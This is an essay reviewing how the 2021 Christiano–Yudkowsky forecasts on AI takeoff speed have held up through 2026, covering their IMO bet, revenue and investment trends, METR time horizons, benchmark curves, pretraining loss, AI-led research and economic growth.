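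He also asked whether scaling curves would look different when a system reached the core of generality. These curves often track *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Yudkowsky asked in return whether the curves had jumped when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Christiano didn't think they had, though he had only one good graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said that the decisive technology might show no big jump on existing tasks but improve much faster on tasks that few people were yet measuring. A smooth loss curve is therefore very weak evidence against his view, though a sudden drop in loss would support it.

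### Who can claim a track record?

This asymmetry annoyed Christiano. Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people who reasoned as Christiano did. But if they made the same forecasts for everything before the end of the world, neither could have the better record. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky answered, "I don't think I know numbers." He preferred to bet that some trends in a large collection would break upward, without saying which, and Christiano was willing if they could agree on how to count the breaks.

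Christiano is right that Yudkowsky can't take credit for surprises he didn't forecast. For the same reason, trends that stay smooth are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, though they count somewhat against his expectation of more upward breaks. Byrnes made a similar argument about language-model revenue and his own view.

A writer on the forum LessWrong repeated Christiano's charge in a 2026 reappraisal of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. The writer still agreed with most of the list but thought the four years of progress since then fit Christiano's view better. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and scientists to make advances by working closely with it. Yudkowsky's warnings depended on phrases like "sufficiently powerful", so no existing system could contradict them. According to the writer, Yudkowsky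 tends to reply that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The writer answered that other people had predicted the path fairly well and might also know more about where it lands.

Commenters disputed this. One gave an example of how steady progress could mislead. Suppose an AI's capability starts 50 units below the level at which it becomes dangerous and rises by one unit a month. Safety tests will go well for 50 months and then stop going well, even though capability never jumped. Another commenter thought Christiano's forecasting record was only modestly better than Yudkowsky's, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own four-year-doubling test, which would mean he no longer considered it the more likely outcome.

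Defenders of the discontinuity view also say that critics are testing it too early. In a LessWrong discussion, one defender wrote that people had always expected the sudden part to begin when AI could do AI research and improve itself, but admitted that the smoothness so far was mildly surprising. An opponent replied that AI was already doing perhaps 20% of their own work, and that nothing magical would happen between 99.99% and 100%.

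The post that started this argument, *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, discusses models that reason step by step before answering ("cot" is short for chain of thought). These models improve roughly with the logarithm of the computing power they use, so developers could preview a model trained with 100 times more computing power by letting the current one think for 100 times longer. A critic in the comments pointed out that this works only until someone finds a better design. A design that was 100 times more efficient would deliver at once the gain that otherwise takes 100 times more computing power. The critic concluded that scaling laws set a minimum for progress but not a maximum. Gradualists can check this version of Yudkowsky's argument, because they expect such large gains to be rare in a crowded field.

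The defenders' test may come soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without humans by the end of 2028. In 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that AI doing all of the AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen", though he didn't want to sound very definite about it. If AI does all the research and progress is only a few times faster than when people did it, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about the stage he was most willing to make predictions about.

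## How the bets and measured trends have turned out since 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for near-term events they disagreed about and found one clear bet, on competition mathematics. Their chats also contain looser forecasts, mostly Christiano's.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems split over two sessions of four and a half hours. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would soon win gold there, and Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than 8% to an AI built before the contest winning gold within the time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16% to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those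 years. He counted problem 3 as the hardest if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and problem 6 otherwise.

Yudkowsky won the bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. A commenter on the post about the bet noted that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

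The outcome Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen, though it came close. Neither system solved problem 6 in 2025. In 2024, DeepMind's AI reached silver-medal level and solved problem 6. But that year problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so under his rule the forecast depended on problem 3, which the AI failed to solve.

The gold medals favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. If no AI had won, the factor would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. Someone who had trusted the two men equally, and had no other evidence, would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit". A commenter thought this was far too much for a forecast neither man had worked on for long, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another commenter believed that most people in deep learning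 would have given a probability above 16%, in which case winning this bet didn't require the discontinuity view.

Christiano explained in advance why the bet would be weak evidence about smoothness. Theorem proving had attracted little money and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so his theory of crowded fields didn't apply to it. He still thought a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit takeoff more than gradual scaling does. Both winning systems were general language models writing proofs in ordinary prose, so the surprise came from the most heavily funded part of AI, where Christiano expects fewer surprises.

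### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a direct counterexample to Christiano's view. A new system called EfficientZero had learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. In his log with Christiano, he said that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He considered this line of work the most AGI-like in the field, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

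The paper reported scores 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought that figure meaningless and wanted to know how much more play an earlier system would have needed to reach the same level. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that MuZero, DeepMind's earlier system, would have needed about four times as much.

Christiano thought a fourfold gain was roughly the usual pace. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the year before, and that the previous year had brought a fourfold one. The record on this test belonged to an academic group's system, and MuZero had never held it. Combining that system's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching ahead would already have beaten the record by a lot. Christiano would have been more surprised if DeepMind had seriously attempted the same problem and failed, and "actually for real surprised" if the paper had turned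 out to be crucial for making robots work.

Yudkowsky answered that the neglect was his point, because when the world begins to end, the decisive work may also be something few people have touched since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more people working on it than language models had in 2021, and he thought EfficientZero's research area was at least a thousand times more neglected than that.

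Christiano's assumption has held up well so far. The strongest systems of 2026 descend from the 2021 language models, and no neglected method has overtaken them. Trial-and-error training of the general kind EfficientZero used became central to language models from 2024, but the largest labs led that work.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that a big language model, trained without any special trick, would translate in real time about as well as a strong bilingual speaker. OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, in May 2024.

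### Coding tools, chips and spending

Christiano was less accurate about revenue. In his chat with Yudkowsky, he guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would quickly ramp up to less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings would bring it to less than $320 million a year by 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its coding tool Claude Code alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, which is about eight doublings from $10 million.

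The path was also bumpier than Christiano described, at least for single products. Claude Code was earning $1 billion a year six months after its public release. But programmers had been paying for AI coding tools since 2022, each somewhat better than the last, and Christiano had said that the size of the steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release products. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for saying that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product like Codex. He would also have won the bet he offered, half seriously, on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast.

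Christiano's forecast about Nvidia was worse. He thought the company was selling its chips at ten times their cost and that competitors would erode this markup. He expected buyers to move away from its chips eventually, and its shares to lag those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that he had lost on the same bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia's profit has since risen from about 36% of revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2022 to 56% in the quarter it reported in November 2026, when it made $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua.

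Yudkowsky made no counterprediction, so he can't claim this as a successful prediction. But he remarked that such a markup seemed "pretty un-Paul-ish", which was a fair remark, because Christiano's argument for smooth progress assumes that rivals quickly close a gap when there is a lot of money in it. This gap was still open after five years, even though there was an enormous amount of money in closing it.

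Christiano did best on total investment. He had bet on trillions of dollars of spending, largely in the hope of future profit, with revenues probably in the trillions too, which Yudkowsky's model almost ruled out. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of about $230 billion in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned about $650 billion for that year, mostly for AI. Including the planned spending, that is more than a trillion dollars in three years. The yearly increases were also well short of a doubling, and Christiano had said it would take a tenfold leap to move him toward Yudkowsky's view.

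Revenue is still far short of trillions, so only half of what Yudkowsky thought was prohibited has happened. He had expected investment to grow this fast mainly if AI could make huge profits that regulators failed to block. Instead, investors put up the money before the profits came. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in a quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were running above $80 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said that a single AGI project spending more than $50 billion would be weak evidence for Christiano's view.

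### Time horizons and the capability index

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures *time horizons*. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, have an AI attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 paper on the measure, warns that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. An AI usually finishes a task much faster than a person does.

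The paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, they would have grown 2.4-fold in the following nine months. According to Kwa, they grew about sixfold, doubling every three and a half months. His error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, so the exact pace is uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours because the test contained too few tasks that long. Growth has sped up but remained continuous. Christiano predicted something like this for the period when AI begins to help with research, while Yudkowsky's view was compatible with it but didn't predict it.

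The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses the values that best fit

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. This lets Epoch compare systems that never took the same tests. In December 2025 it found that the best system's index had risen about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. That is also faster growth without a visible jump. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering.

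### ARC-AGI-3

The formula also helps with ARC-AGI-3, whose scores look far more abrupt. This test puts an AI into small game-like worlds without instructions, leaving it to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

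Steady growth in *C* would look like a discontinuity on this benchmark, where scores went from 1% to 79% in eight months, because a score between 0 and 100% has to follow an S-shaped curve. The score stays near zero while a system is well below the benchmark's difficulty, then rises quickly as the system passes it. The designers had also built the test around what models of early 2026 couldn't do, so there was no earlier trend to compare the jump with.

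The time scores take to rise from near zero to near the maximum is more informative. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's best model scored 3% in May 2025 and 95.8% in November 2026, 18 months later. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 made most of that climb in eight months. Yudkowsky weakly predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first competence to surpassing the best humans. These results fit his prediction, but they fit about equally well with Christiano's expectation that progress speeds up.

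### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the hardest of these trends for Christiano to explain. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its successive base models predicted unseen text from the company's own code. METR (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

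This is a trend break, though a change of slope rather than a sudden drop. AI Impacts counted an advance as a discontinuity if it came at least ten years early. Eleven months at seven times the old pace make about 6.4 years of progress, so loss is roughly five and a half years ahead of the earlier trend. If the new pace continues, the lead will pass ten years in the autumn of 2027.

Pretraining at OpenAI is about as crowded and well funded as research gets, so a very large gain from a single new idea there would count against Christiano. But he also expected progress to accelerate once AI took over part of the research. A sevenfold speed-up could come from either cause, and the loss curve would look the same in both cases.

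### How much of AI research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based these figures on its own models' ratings of the work.

In 2021 Christiano's marker for this stage was an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress, counting all the real bottlenecks. Claude's 26% share of the work isn't enough by itself to meet that mark. Even if Claude did its share instantly, people working at their old speed would take as long as before to do the other 74%, so research would go at most 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. The real speed-up may be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead. According to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September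 2026.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would automate AI research gradually, before the end of the world. The automation has been gradual so far, but it may still be fast. The ratio of Claude-led work to other work rose at least 35-fold in six months. If it rose by the same factor again, Claude would be leading about 92% of the work by February 2027. Two measurements are too few to support that forecast, but they show how a smooth handover could be complete within a year.

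### The economic test

World output still grows at about 3% a year, far below the pace Christiano's four-year-doubling test requires. In 2021 he thought a year of 10% growth before the end was "very likely", while Yudkowsky expected growth to stay about the same however good AI became. AI has become very good and growth hasn't changed, so on this point the evidence currently favors Yudkowsky.

Under this test, the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts, but the economy has already grown at just 3% a year in some of the years that would count toward the four-year doubling. The table shows how fast it would have to grow from 2027 on to make up for them.

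| First one-year doubling begins in January | Four-year period before it | Growth needed each year from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2024–2027 | 83% |
| 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37% |
| 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25% |
| 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% |

If AI transforms the economy before about 2030, takeoff will almost certainly count as fast, even if benchmark progress was smooth until then. Christiano anticipated this in 2021. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen to his forecast if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said that some of its important assumptions would have failed and that he "wouldn't put much stock in it at that point". One commenter on the discussion logs noticed that short timelines and slow takeoff were in tension, and that Christiano and Cotra mostly responded by doubting the short timelines. The commenter doubted slow takeoff instead, which now looks like the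 better choice.

Forecasters still disagree about the dates. Patel hosted two of them on his podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time for a four-year doubling.

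Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but a transformed world only much later, which amounts to expecting a very slow takeoff. She proposes to measure takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. Supposing AI could do all the intellectual work in fields like batteries, robotics and spacecraft in 2028, she asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in each calendar year.

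Christiano himself seems to have moved toward a fast takeoff. He gave slow takeoff about a 70% chance in 2021. In 2026, a LessWrong commenter who had talked to him a few days earlier put his figure at 40%. The 40% is second-hand, but it fits what he has said in public since. In November 2026, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk that AI actually takes over in that time at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Many others were revising their timelines that month in response to a METR report (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

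If superintelligence arrived within a year and doubled output soon afterwards, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. That possibility alone would limit the chance of a slow takeoff to about two thirds, and any chance of superintelligence arriving in the next few years after that would lower the limit further.

Under his post on the Olympiad bet, Christiano also sketched terms for a bet on economic growth. Yudkowsky would win if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that AI research by AI would leave no time for rapid growth. Christiano thought it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win before 2045 "unless the world ends".
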